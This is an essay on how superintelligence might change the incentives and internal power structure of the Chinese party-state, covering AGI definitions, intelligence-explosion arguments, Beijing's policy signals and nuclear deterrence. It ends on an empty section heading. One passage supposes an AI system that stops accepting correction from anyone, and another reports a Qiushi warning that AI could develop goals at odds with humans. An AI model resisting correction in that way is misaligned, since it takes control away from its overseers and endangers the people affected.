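# How superintelligence could change the strategic incentives and power structure of the Chinese state

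## The Chinese party-state and what superintelligence means

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would be far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers and officials debate how it would change relations between states and how governments hold on to power, often with a focus on China. China is the main competitor of the United States in AI, and a single party, the Chinese Communist Party, directs its government, courts, army and, increasingly, its large firms. Scholars call this arrangement a party-state.

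Evidence is thin on both superintelligence, which does not exist, and the Chinese leadership, which works in secret. Isaac Kardon, an editor of Chiu, Kardon and Kelly's *The Life of the Party* (2025), a collection of essays on the Party's first century, writes that foreign scholars have lost much of their access to archives, officials and reliable data. Most claims about what superintelligence would do to China are therefore inferences from how the Party has behaved so far.

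### AGI and superintelligence

Discussions of superintelligence usually begin with its precursor, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as competent humans, though the exact bar varies. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score a system on ten equally weighted abilities drawn from human intelligence testing, including reasoning and long-term memory. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, set a higher bar, requiring AI to match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. Some doubt that the term means much. According to *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so matching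 it cannot make a machine general, and the speed at which a system adapts to new tasks would be a better measure.

Definitions of superintelligence differ in how capable a system must be. A system could outperform any single expert and still fall short of what thousands of experts achieve together in a ministry or a laboratory. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, defines a superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of humans. Such a system could in principle do a ministry's work, rather than only that of an exceptionally good employee. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper whose contributors include academics and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, points out that AI could become superhuman in hacking or mathematics long before it is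 superhuman in general.

Since September 2026 the word has also had a much looser official meaning in the United States. President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order, as quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, applies the new name to everything that federal law already counts as AI. That covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, including film recommenders. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warned of confusion with the researchers' sense of the word. An American official who proposes super intelligence rules to Beijing may mean rules for chatbots.

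Some researchers expect superintelligence to follow AGI quickly because AI research is itself cognitive work. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems that are good at research enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at running costs like today's, the computing power available to one leading company could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. If the loop compressed years of progress into months, the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

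Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends largely on how fast new ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues express this with a quantity *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress slows when *r* is below 1, holds steady at exactly 1, and accelerates above 1. They cite estimates from historical data that put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI, with wide uncertainty. If *r* stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

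Several things could get in the way of an intelligence explosion. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and if those experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that the loop also needs AI to master new kinds of research task, because making AI cheaper at the tasks it already performs eventually stops helping when the remaining tasks hold up progress. A weak version of the loop is already running. Anthropic reports that AI carried out 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March. That figure is self-reported, and Chan and colleagues judge that the gains have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion. Even if an explosion happened,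 there would be a gap between invention and use, since sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues note that brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production.

### Who holds power in China

Xi Jinping rules through his Party offices. He has been general secretary of the Communist Party and chairman of its Central Military Commission since 2012. He is also president, a state office that carries far less power than the other two.

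The Party bodies below Xi get smaller toward the top. A national congress meets every five years, next in the second half of 2027, when observers widely expect Xi to seek another term, according to Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* The congress elects a Central Committee, which CNA's *China names new Central Military Commission vice chair* reports has about 200 full members and 170 alternates. The Central Committee seldom meets, and between meetings the Politburo, a group of around two dozen senior leaders, exercises its functions. The Politburo's seven-member Standing Committee takes the most important decisions, according to Outlook India's *China's Politburo Explained*. Each body formally elects the one above it, but in practice the people at the top settle most of the names beforehand, and outsiders learn the result when the new leaders appear on stage.

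The People's Liberation Army is the Party's army. It takes orders from the Central Military Commission, not the government; a state commission of the same name exists, but Xi chairs both (The Rio Times, *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, 2026). The commission had seven members in 2022, and purges have since reduced it to Xi and one general. In an essay in Chiu and colleagues' collection, Yali Chen argues that Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping had unquestioned authority over the army because they had led it in the civil war, and that every later leader has had to secure its loyalty.

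Civilian agencies handle most day-to-day domestic control. The Ministry of Public Security runs the national police, and the Ministry of State Security handles espionage and counter-espionage. A Party committee for political and legal affairs supervises both, along with the courts and prosecutors. Since 2018, the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force for riots and similar emergencies, has taken its orders from the Central Military Commission. A general secretary who lost control of the commission would therefore lose both the army and the domestic forces of last resort.

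China's most important AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices online content and shares its staff with the office of a Party commission that Xi chairs. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment before offering the public generative AI services that could sway public opinion. The agency's mandate began with censorship, and the technical danger of an AI system escaping its operators' control falls outside that original mandate.

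The provinces carry out much of what Beijing decides, each under a Party secretary who outranks the governor. The provinces' interests differ. Yeling Tan, also writing in Chiu and colleagues' collection, describes a coastal economy that depends on exports and an interior that leans towards state-led investment. Provincial leaders also sit on the Central Committee. Ten of its alternates, including the governors of Shanxi and Zhejiang, became full members in October 2026.

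Private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek build many of China's leading AI models, and the Party controls them less directly than it controls state-owned enterprises. Wendy Leutert and Sarah Eaton, in the same collection, note that the state gives state-owned companies explicit targets and controls their executives' pay and careers. It has no such routine control over the founders of private companies, though it has plenty of influence over them. Meg Rithmire describes the relationship as "rule by market", in which the Party accommodates private business, then strikes at it when it becomes politically inconvenient, and owners learn to plan for the short term. The Chinese organisations most likely to come near superintelligence may therefore be ones the Party steers through permission and fear, with less direct control over personnel than it has in a state bank or an army corps.

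### Regime security

Regime security means the survival of Communist Party rule, as distinct from the safety of the country or its people. Chinese officials call it political security. It is part of the overall national security concept, which Xi presented in April 2014 at the first meeting of a new National Security Commission. The concept extends national security to about twenty fields, including territory, finance, food, the deep sea and AI.

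The Chinese government ranks political security above the other fields of national security. *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025), a government white paper, describes the people's safety as the purpose of national security and political security as its foundation and "lifeline". It defines political security as centring on the security of "state power" and of the political system, which for China means keeping the Party in power and preserving the socialist system. The Chinese text is blunter than the English. The word translated as "state power" is *zhengquan*, which can equally mean "regime", and the Chinese text describes the Party's leadership and ruling position as the most fundamental matter of all. *Zhengquan* also comes first in the list of China's core interests, ahead of sovereignty and territorial integrity.

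Official doctrine does not allow for a conflict between the Party's safety and the nation's. The white paper describes the Party, the people and the country as "an inseparable whole" and warns that without political security China would fragment and fall into disarray. An outside analyst has to consider the two separately. A foreign invasion would threaten both. A peaceful handover of power to an elected opposition, with the borders intact and the economy growing, would end the regime but might leave the country quite safe, yet the doctrine would class it as a catastrophe. A government can also survive a national disaster, as the Party survived the famine that killed millions of Chinese citizens around 1960.

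Chinese conduct fits the doctrine reasonably well. In January 2022, after security forces in Kazakhstan had fired on demonstrators, Xi sent the Kazakh president a message praising his decisive measures and opposing any foreign attempt to start a "colour revolution". The Party uses this term for a popular uprising that it believes the West has instigated. Matthew Johnson, describing the episode in Chiu and colleagues' collection, calls such praise for a neighbour's use of deadly force unprecedented. Jude Blanchette, another contributor, traces the underlying fear to the Party's near-destruction by its Nationalist rivals in 1927 and to the protests of 1989, which were followed by the Soviet collapse. He considers many of these fears reasonable but thinks others are close to paranoia, since leaders without a tested popular mandate tend to overestimate the danger of revolts and coups.

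The white paper is a public message, so it is better evidence of what the leadership wants officials and foreigners to regard as its priorities than of its private calculations. von Sydow (2025), in *Sources of instability*, finds it more specific about foreign threats than domestic ones, with an undertone of worry that internal stability is under strain. The white paper also instructs officials to stop non-political risks from growing into political ones. This instruction is important for AI because it makes a failure or an unexpected ability in a powerful AI system the Party's concern as soon as it could affect who rules.

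### Four questions that people run together

Arguments about superintelligence and China often treat the country as one player with one interest. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's line, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" For the Chinese state, that claim raises at least four separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

How superintelligence would change China's position abroad depends on whether any country could gain a decisive strategic advantage, and whether that country would be China or a rival. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one country to impose its will on all others.

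Superintelligence could also affect the Party's hold on Chinese society. Governments need people to police streets, collect taxes and obey orders. Chan and colleagues suggest that automating key state functions could reduce how much human cooperation anyone needs to seize or keep power. This could happen even in a country with no military lead.

A very capable AI system would also be a resource inside the party-state, and the balance of power among the leaders would depend partly on whether the general secretary, the army, a security ministry or a company gave it instructions.

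The question of what Beijing would want comes last, because the answer depends on what the leaders believe about the other three questions and on whose interests prevail when they disagree. Many writers move straight from the first question to this one, reasoning that China must be racing for superintelligence because it would bring dominance. Rendall and colleagues take the prospect of dominance seriously, but judge that China does not yet appear bent on such a race.

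Superintelligence could strengthen China against other states while making the Party less secure. For example, if a Chinese laboratory built a system able to find every American missile submarine at sea, it would threaten the core of America's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. But the system would need access to China's own satellites, sensors and military networks, and some group of people would have to run it. If they were military officers, they might be able to use it to locate the general secretary's bodyguards as easily as submarines. If Xi alone commanded it, the rest of the Politburo would lose whatever means they had of restraining him, so they would have reason to obstruct the project before it was finished. And if the system stopped accepting correction from anyone, which researchers call loss of control, the Party would face a new rival inside its own command network.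 A more ordinary system that sorted petitions and camera footage for the police could tighten the Party's hold at home without changing the military balance, and a leadership that ranks political security first might well prefer it.

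## What Beijing says and does about superintelligence

American officials and AI companies often describe China as racing the United States to AGI or superintelligence. In early 2025, ChinaTalk published *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" over whether it is. The question is hard to settle because the Chinese state could be spending heavily on AI for at least four reasons. It might want to build superintelligence before anyone else, or it might want Chinese companies to match the best American models. It might also want AI used in every factory, hospital and government office, which economists call diffusion, or a supply of advanced chips that no foreign government can cut off.

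### How to tell the four aims apart

Spending totals are weak evidence of which of the four aims Beijing is pursuing, because all four need chips and so could explain a large chip fund. How the state uses the chips is better evidence.

A government racing to build superintelligence would gather tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in a few places and give them to a few teams. It would move its best researchers into the programme and keep the results secret, since a lead is worth less once rivals can copy it. Its leaders would tell officials that superintelligence was close. China's "two bombs, one satellite" programme, which dates from the 1950s, was a similar project and produced the country's nuclear weapons and first satellite.

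Catching up with American models is a more modest goal, and a government could pursue it without believing in superintelligence. It could leave companies to copy whatever works abroad. One common shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The companies might also publish their models for anyone to use, because followers gain more from sharing than leaders do.

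If diffusion were the aim, officials would set targets for how many people and firms use AI, subsidise customers, and care more about cheap models than the most capable ones. A government that put self-reliance first would push its companies to use Chinese chips even when foreign ones were better, and accept slower progress. This conflicts with racing to superintelligence, so Beijing's choices about chips help show its priorities.

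### The Politburo session of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, its second on the subject after one in October 2018. At these sessions, held roughly every six weeks, an outside expert lectures, the members discuss, and Xi gives a speech from which officials learn what he wants. The fullest public account of the 2025 session comes from Xinhua, the state news agency. *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) is an English translation of that account by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

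Xi called AI a strategic technology and said China needed breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools to "win superiority" in it. He told officials to concentrate on mastering high-end chips and foundational software, and to keep the work oriented toward applications. He also told them to face China's disparities head-on, an admission that it trails in places.

Xi did not mention superintelligence at the Politburo study session, at least in the published account. Helen Toner of CSET pointed this out in the *Forum* of Stanford's DigiChina project, which collected short responses to the session from specialists. She also found no reference to large language models, reasoning models, agents or AGI. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, works on computer vision and pattern recognition, an older branch of the field. Toner rightly treats the text as only a brief glimpse of the leadership's thinking,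 since leaders who intended to race would have good reason to keep superintelligence out of a document that Washington was certain to read.

The other contributors disagreed about what the session meant. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that China thinks it can win its competition with the United States through AI adoption, without chasing AGI. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute saw the session as a response to an existential threat and said it meant "game on for AI supremacy". He thought Chinese leaders increasingly believe that the United States wants AGI to gain a decisive strategic advantage over them. Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, thought officials quietly favoured AGI as long as it was useful to the economy and had basic safeguards. She rejected the common assumption that the Party would never permit a superhuman machine for fear of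 losing control of it.

Xi also said that AI brings "unprecedented" risks, without specifying which, and called for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, noted that Chinese leaders had not used the word "unprecedented" about AI risks before.

### "AGI" in Chinese plans

The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either artificial general intelligence in the American sense or general-purpose AI, as opposed to a system that only recognises faces. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) examined hundreds of Chinese documents that use the term and concluded that it refers to a search for more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of human intelligence, match it or exceed it.

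The ambiguity has already misled people once. In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo stressed the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. ChinaTalk's Believer takes this as a turn toward AGI. The Skeptic replies that a couple of months later the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, ran an article explaining the phrase as the opposite of specialised AI. The Party often uses such articles to show officials how to read a new slogan, so the Skeptic's interpretation is more convincing.

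The next big document was the "AI+" plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. It aims to put AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. It calls for smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, followed by an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society" by 2035. Outsiders seem unsure what the percentages measure, a problem raised in a *Foreign Policy* article that Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля* summarises. Still, the penetration targets are about how widely AI is used, and China could meet them without any advance in the best models.

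The National People's Congress approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, in March 2026. The plan encourages work on multimodal AI, agents, robots and swarms, and says China should explore development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng* (AGI). *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, by the consultancy Trivium China, calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Trivium reads the word "explore" as a sign that Beijing either doubts that building ever larger models is the only route or does not want to tie national strategy to a contested idea. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, adds that the wording implies no near-term date.

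Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan, but AGI gets only part of one sentence. The premier's annual work report, which sets priorities for the coming year, left AGI out altogether, as Costigan points out in the same collection. She infers that officials regard AGI as worthwhile long-term research but are not relying on its arrival. By contrast, the plan's drafters demanded "extraordinary measures" and "decisive breakthroughs" for chips and other core technologies.

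### Local programmes, money and chips

Chinese cities and provinces use the term AGI much more freely than the central government does. The most detailed account of their programmes is Johnson's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a research group in Washington. In 2020 the city of Beijing, backed by two national ministries, set up the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence under Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher who had returned from California. Its task is to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans. In 2023 the city announced measures to pool computing power, fund research on large models and explore "new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-inspired systems. Anhui province adopted a three-year AGI plan and co-hosted a contest that drew more than 300 teams. Shanghai started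 an AGI programme in April 2025, the same month as the Politburo session.

The programmes are real but small, and most of their applications are everyday ones. ChinaTalk's Skeptic observes that the details concern health care, city management and self-driving cars. When the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology made AGI a focus of one funding round, it grouped AGI with the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects were to build data centres of 1,024 chips each, while American companies at the time were building clusters of around 100,000.

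National funding is also large and spread widely. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years for the AI industry, a category that ranged from chips and algorithms to biomanufacturing and new materials. State-guided funds invested more than $184 billion in Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to economists cited in a *New York Times* report that Enikos' *Σι Τζινπίνγκ* summarises. By comparison, private investors in the United States put $285 billion into AI in 2025 alone.

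The location of China's chips is better evidence of its leaders' beliefs about AGI than its spending. China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 by some estimates, enough for several clusters on the American scale, but they were scattered across many small data centres and often stood idle. The Skeptic concludes that nobody with power in China believes in AGI strongly enough to gather the chips together. In the DigiChina responses to the Five-Year Plan, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China instead attributes the scattering to local governments, which raced to build data centres to meet official targets, often without regard to demand, and to state enterprises and agencies, which preferred to keep servers on their own premises. These pressures would have scattered the chips whatever China's leaders believed, so the scattering is weaker evidence of disbelief than the Skeptic supposes.

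The new Five-Year Plan is meant to correct some of this by pooling computing power nationally and sending work to idle data centres. This mostly helps companies run existing models, because training a very large model requires chips packed closely together. Triolo notes that the plan's drafters also want to explore "ultra-large" computing clusters. So far the commitment is only to explore them, but if the state built them and reserved them for a few teams, its policy would look much more like a race.

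Beijing is already acting to favour domestic chips. The Ministry of Finance has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products when officials compare bids, and subsidies have reportedly halved electricity costs for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, contrasts this pressure with the leadership's tolerance of distillation. Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu have all been accused of large-scale copying from stronger models, and the authorities have not pressed them to stop in the way they have pressed companies to buy Chinese hardware. Beijing is evidently more concerned about depending on foreign chips than about learning from foreign models. That fits self-reliance and catching up better than a race to superintelligence, in which the state would want its best laboratories to use the best chips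 available, whoever made them.

### What the heads of Chinese companies say

In China, explicit talk of superintelligence comes mainly from business leaders. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said "Our destination is AGI". Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, has talked about research on superintelligence and on keeping it aligned with human wishes. Robin Li of Baidu is more doubtful, and has said that today's most powerful AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there.

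Some of this is salesmanship. Wu once defined AGI as AI that can perform more than 80% of human capabilities, and reasoned that it would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of the world's output. Shareholders can like that argument without believing in an intelligence explosion. A company might pursue the replacement of paid labour for profit whether or not any government was racing to build AGI.

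But the companies have backed the talk with money. In early 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan over three years, about $17.5 billion a year. Amazon alone had spent $77.8 billion in 2024, and ChinaTalk's Skeptic emphasized that gap. By autumn 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had raised a $29.6 billion loan to help lift its capital spending to as much as $70 billion, according to OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국* (2026). Tencent's capital spending in the second quarter rose 176% from a year earlier. American companies have also raised their spending, but the Skeptic could no longer call the Chinese firms half-hearted.

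The purpose of the spending is less clear. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, handled 63 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day at the end of 2025 and 180 trillion by June 2026. Serving that demand takes many chips, which a company would buy even if it had no interest in AGI. In a panel discussion among leading model developers, transcribed in Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, Tang Jie wanted the government to ease the pressure on start-ups and treat small firms as fairly as big ones. The panel also heard that China has few people willing to bet on entirely new approaches. Both are concerns of people in a competitive industry, and neither suggests that a national crash programme is already supporting them.

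Some Chinese developers now talk openly about the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Wu's remark about the ultimate goal is an obvious exception, but the impression would explain why some companies sound relaxed while pursuing self-improving systems.

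### The dispute over whether China is racing

Johnson makes the fullest case that AGI is a "top-priority project" for the Party. He traces the goal from the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which named general AI as a research subject, through the local programmes of the early 2020s to the AI+ plan. He treats diffusion and frontier research as a single strategy, in which putting AI into the economy brings growth and public support, and frontier breakthroughs bring independence from foreign technology. In his account, the state supplies computing power and standards while companies do the inventing. Hannas and colleagues partly support this argument. They read the 2017 plan's goal of a "first mover advantage" as implying an ever-widening lead, because AI might one day produce better versions of itself.

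Johnson is right that a government can want both diffusion and AGI, so evidence that it wants one does not prove it has given up the other. But his account is hard to square with the documents that Chinese officials take their orders from. Xi's 2025 speech and the 2026 work report do not mention AGI, and the Five-Year Plan mentions it only as something to explore, which would be odd for a top-priority project. The phrases Johnson quotes from the AI+ plan concern agents, scientific models and "AI-native enterprises", and none of them contains the Chinese term for AGI. He also treats Wu's statement about superintelligence as a sign of what the party-state thinks, although Wu heads a private company and has his own reasons for saying it. If diffusion and AGI are treated as a single goal, even a robot on an assembly line becomes evidence of a push for AGI, and it is hard to see what evidence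 could count against Johnson's account.

The opposing view, which Loke holds and which ChinaTalk found stronger on balance, easily explains the official documents. It also explains why the authorities made Baidu wait months in 2023 for permission to release its chatbot, a delay that a government in a hurry would have avoided. Foreign commentators tend to see a race in what are only announcements of ambition, such as a provincial AGI contest. Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the institute GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities.

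The sceptics' view also fits some of the evidence poorly. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* in February 2025 that the world was moving from weak to strong AI and that AI was the "strategic commanding height" of great-power competition. This is hard to reconcile with a leadership that wants AI only to improve factories. The sceptics do not explain why the planners included AGI in the Five-Year Plan either.

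A country short of advanced chips would emphasise applications whatever its aims. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the Chinese industry's different direction to both the constraints on it and Beijing's policy, and the two are hard to separate from outside. Open models are similarly ambiguous evidence. Chinese companies give away many of their best models, and Premier Li Qiang has praised them for leading the world in open-source AI. A government that expected those models to decide the balance of power would be unlikely to encourage this. But Charles Sun of Yale, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, points out that giving models away also makes commercial sense for a company with too few chips. Chorzempa adds that nothing in the Five-Year Plan stops a firm such as Alibaba from closing its models later. The sceptics therefore explain well what the Chinese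 state is doing now, but much less well what it would do with as many chips as it wanted. Neither side's evidence would reveal a secret programme, although one on the necessary scale would be hard to hide.

ChinaTalk's editors said they would reconsider their view if the government or large investors began to centralise resources radically and changed their tone in public. The second half of 2026 produced only partial signs of either. On 8 July Xi told a gathering of scientists that the rise of AI was both spurring China on and pressing it hard, as quoted in 聯合新聞網's *「人工智能」主題 兩次進入中共中央政治局的集體學習議程* (2026). Nine days later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he returned to familiar themes, promoting the AI+ policy and comparing AI to a powerful horse that needs a rider, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026). In October the Party leadership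 and the State Council issued 19 measures on new industries, described in VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*. The measures again pushed adoption, self-reliance and risk monitoring, but also discouraged speculative and duplicative investment. This could eventually concentrate chips in fewer hands, though the stated purpose is to prevent waste.

The sharpest change came in mid-November, when *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, as jacquesthibs reports in the same post. Some readers think the article reflects the journal's own view and not a shift in policy, and it doesn't call for slowing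 down. But ignorance can no longer explain why Chinese leaders say so little about superintelligence, since their own theorists are now writing about it. A leader who took the warning seriously might want to hold the technology back, or might decide that it was too dangerous to let the Americans build it first.

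## Whether superintelligence would give one state lasting military superiority

A Chinese leader has most reason to fear an American superintelligence if the first country to build one would gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of that term, which requires technological and other advantages large enough for "complete world domination".

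An ordinary military lead gives a country much less than a decisive advantage. The political scientist James Fearon uses North Korea to show this in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the American research organisation RAND. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea and a vastly larger economy, but it cannot safely invade the country and has had no noticeable success in forcing it to give up its weapons. Before 1945, a state that weak would have needed a powerful ally to survive. A decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed country therefore requires a way to prevent retaliation.

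People who expect superintelligence to give one state lasting military superiority claim that AI capable of research will speed up science, that faster science will yield better weapons and hacking tools, that these will be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent, and that the country that has them will stay ahead long enough to use them. Any of these claims could be true while the next one is false.

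### The comparison with the Gulf War

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, says he thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be decisive in war. He expects superintelligence to mean billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. His main comparison is the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks, and had plenty of time to dig in. The coalition's ground forces beat it in 100 hours. Aschenbrenner counts 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and 31 coalition tanks lost against more than 3,000. He attributes the result to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in guided munitions, sensors, stealth and tank sights.

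The Gulf War shows how much a technological lead helps an army that already has the equipment. Coalition crews had trained for years on tanks and aircraft that existed in large numbers, whereas a country that had just built a superintelligence would at first have only designs. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so American leaders did not have to consider whether winning might provoke a nuclear strike on an American city.

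Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. Better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, he argues, and millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip into enemy territory and sabotage nuclear forces. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. If the intelligence explosion were fast, he thinks a lead of months might be enough, because superhuman hacking could shut down the armed forces of a country that had nothing comparable. He accepts that the limits of science are unknown and that many frictions could slow these developments.

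Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report that likens a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But smallpox and many thousands of local allies also helped Cortés, so his victory is poor evidence of what better weapons achieve by themselves.

### From faster research to better weapons

The claim that AI can speed up research has the most support, because AI already does part of the work at the companies that build it. But faster research does not necessarily widen the gap between leader and follower. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe AI progress as a series of capability levels. People who favour racing tend to assume that some level will give its owner power over everyone below, including a rival only one level down. Power might instead depend on the size of the gap, so that a country at level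 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Catching up may also be easier than advancing, partly because followers can distil the leader's models. An intelligence explosion could open a large gap quickly, but it would also make it harder for the leader to keep control of its own systems, and a state that lost control of them would have no advantage to use.

A state must then turn better science into better weapons. Fearon gives the example of a brilliant design for drone swarms. Someone must build the factories, settle thousands of small production questions, and persuade parts of an army with conflicting interests to reorganise around the new weapon. AI can advise on all of this, but it cannot remove the conflicts of interest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and that slow progress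 in robotics may limit those numbers.

Software avoids most of these delays because it doesn't have to be built in a factory. Fearon expects AI to speed up attacks on military networks. If only one side could find every intruder in its own systems while disabling the enemy's communications and sensors, it would have a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a while. If both sides had the tools, neither could be sure that its own equipment would work when needed. He thinks this uncertainty could make war slightly less likely, since complicated operations would become riskier to start.

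For China, the conventional advantage would matter most around Taiwan. In one of Fearon's examples, China uses AI to aim missiles faster and more accurately as it tries to disable American forces early in an attack on the island. American bases in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. But he guesses that better targeting would generally favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance, and an invasion fleet crossing the Taiwan Strait would be very exposed. Whichever side it favoured, a local advantage could decide a war over Taiwan and still leave China and the United States able to destroy each other.

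### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

A country has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after an enemy attacks first. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, Lalwani and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discuss three ways AI might remove this ability. AI could help an attacker find and destroy all the country's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that command them, or improve missile defences enough to stop any that the country launched in response.

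Fearon thinks a determined country could block all three. To destroy the weapons, an attacker would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment, with thousands of sensors, missiles and people all working as planned. The defender could make this harder by using decoys and moving its weapons at random. If a general picks a route by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligence could not predict the choice before the order goes out. Physics might allow such a prediction in principle, but the machine could not get the detailed information about the toss that it would need.

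The effects of a cyberattack on command networks would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the networks recovered. The defender could also disconnect its most important systems from outside networks and protect its radio orders with random codes printed on paper.

A country could try to get around missile defences by delivering nuclear weapons by means other than ordinary missiles. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country could hide small nuclear devices in enemy territory or send them into enemy ports on uncrewed submarines. Russia has worked on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

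Fearon's most general point is that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike. Managers of an air traffic system learn how often it fails because it runs every day, but an attack on another country's whole nuclear arsenal would happen once, so any estimate of its chances of success would rest on simulations full of untested assumptions. He accepts that he would have no answer to an AI that could control people's minds, though he considers such an AI fanciful.

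Rendall and colleagues doubt that humans can tell what a superintelligence could not do. They compare people who speculate about whether one could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon replies that if we assume AI could have any power consistent with physics, there is nothing left to discuss, and the only rational policy would be to destroy AI research everywhere. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI accepts that Aschenbrenner could be right but suggests that nuclear arsenals might prove quite resistant.

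Fearon's argument requires only that an attacker could never be confident a disarming strike would work, because failure could mean losing cities. Its weak point is that leaders might not insist on a test. If an AI system had been right about everything else for several years, a president or general secretary might also trust its estimate of whether a nuclear strike would succeed. Fearon also concedes that AI could improve the odds of a first strike without making it safe, which would make a crisis more dangerous even if no leader had planned an attack.

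### China's arsenal and its army's plans for AI

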